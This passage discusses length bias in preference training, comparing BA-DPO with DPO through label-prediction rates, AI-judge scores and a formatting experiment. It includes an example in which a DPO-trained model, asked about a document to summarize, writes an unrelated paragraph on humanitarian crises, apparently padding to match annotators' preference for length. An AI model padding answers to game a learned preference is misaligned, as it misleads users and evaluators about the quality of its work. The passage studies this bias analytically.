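If length or formatting is part of quality, BA-DPO removes something annotators were right to want. Ferrara and colleagues accept that longer answers are sometimes better, so they rely on the prediction gap instead of treating the reference policy's length as the goal. But a gap of zero is the right target only if length is unrelated to quality. If longer answers were much better, annotators would agree more on pairs that differ in length, and even an unbiased model would predict those labels more accurately.

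After BA-DPO, the 0.5B model could barely predict the annotators' choices. In one set of runs, the model trained with DPO correctly predicted 64% of held-out labels where length differed and 52% of the rest, while the one trained with BA-DPO predicted 53% and 52%. Most of what the small model had learned about these choices was the annotators' preference for length.

The judge's scores give some reason to think that the extra length of DPO's answers was unnecessary. At 0.5B, BA-DPO and DPO both scored −0.66, up from −1.34 for the reference policy, even though BA-DPO's answers were shorter and this judge tends to score long answers higher. But at 8B, BA-DPO scored 6.1 and DPO 6.5. That gap could come from the judge's length bias or from BA-DPO's answers containing less useful content.

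In the formatting experiment, the researchers removed the markup before scoring, and BA-DPO did about as well as DPO. This suggests that BA-DPO's wording was no worse, but a comparison without markup can't show whether readers benefit from headings and lists.

Some added length is useless. In an example from Afzali and colleagues, a user says they have a document to summarize. Before preference training, the model asks for the document, but after DPO it writes a paragraph about humanitarian crises in poor countries. A developer who values detail could declare a narrower attribute than length in BA-DPO, such as repeated sentences, but the model would then keep the rest of the labellers' preference for length.
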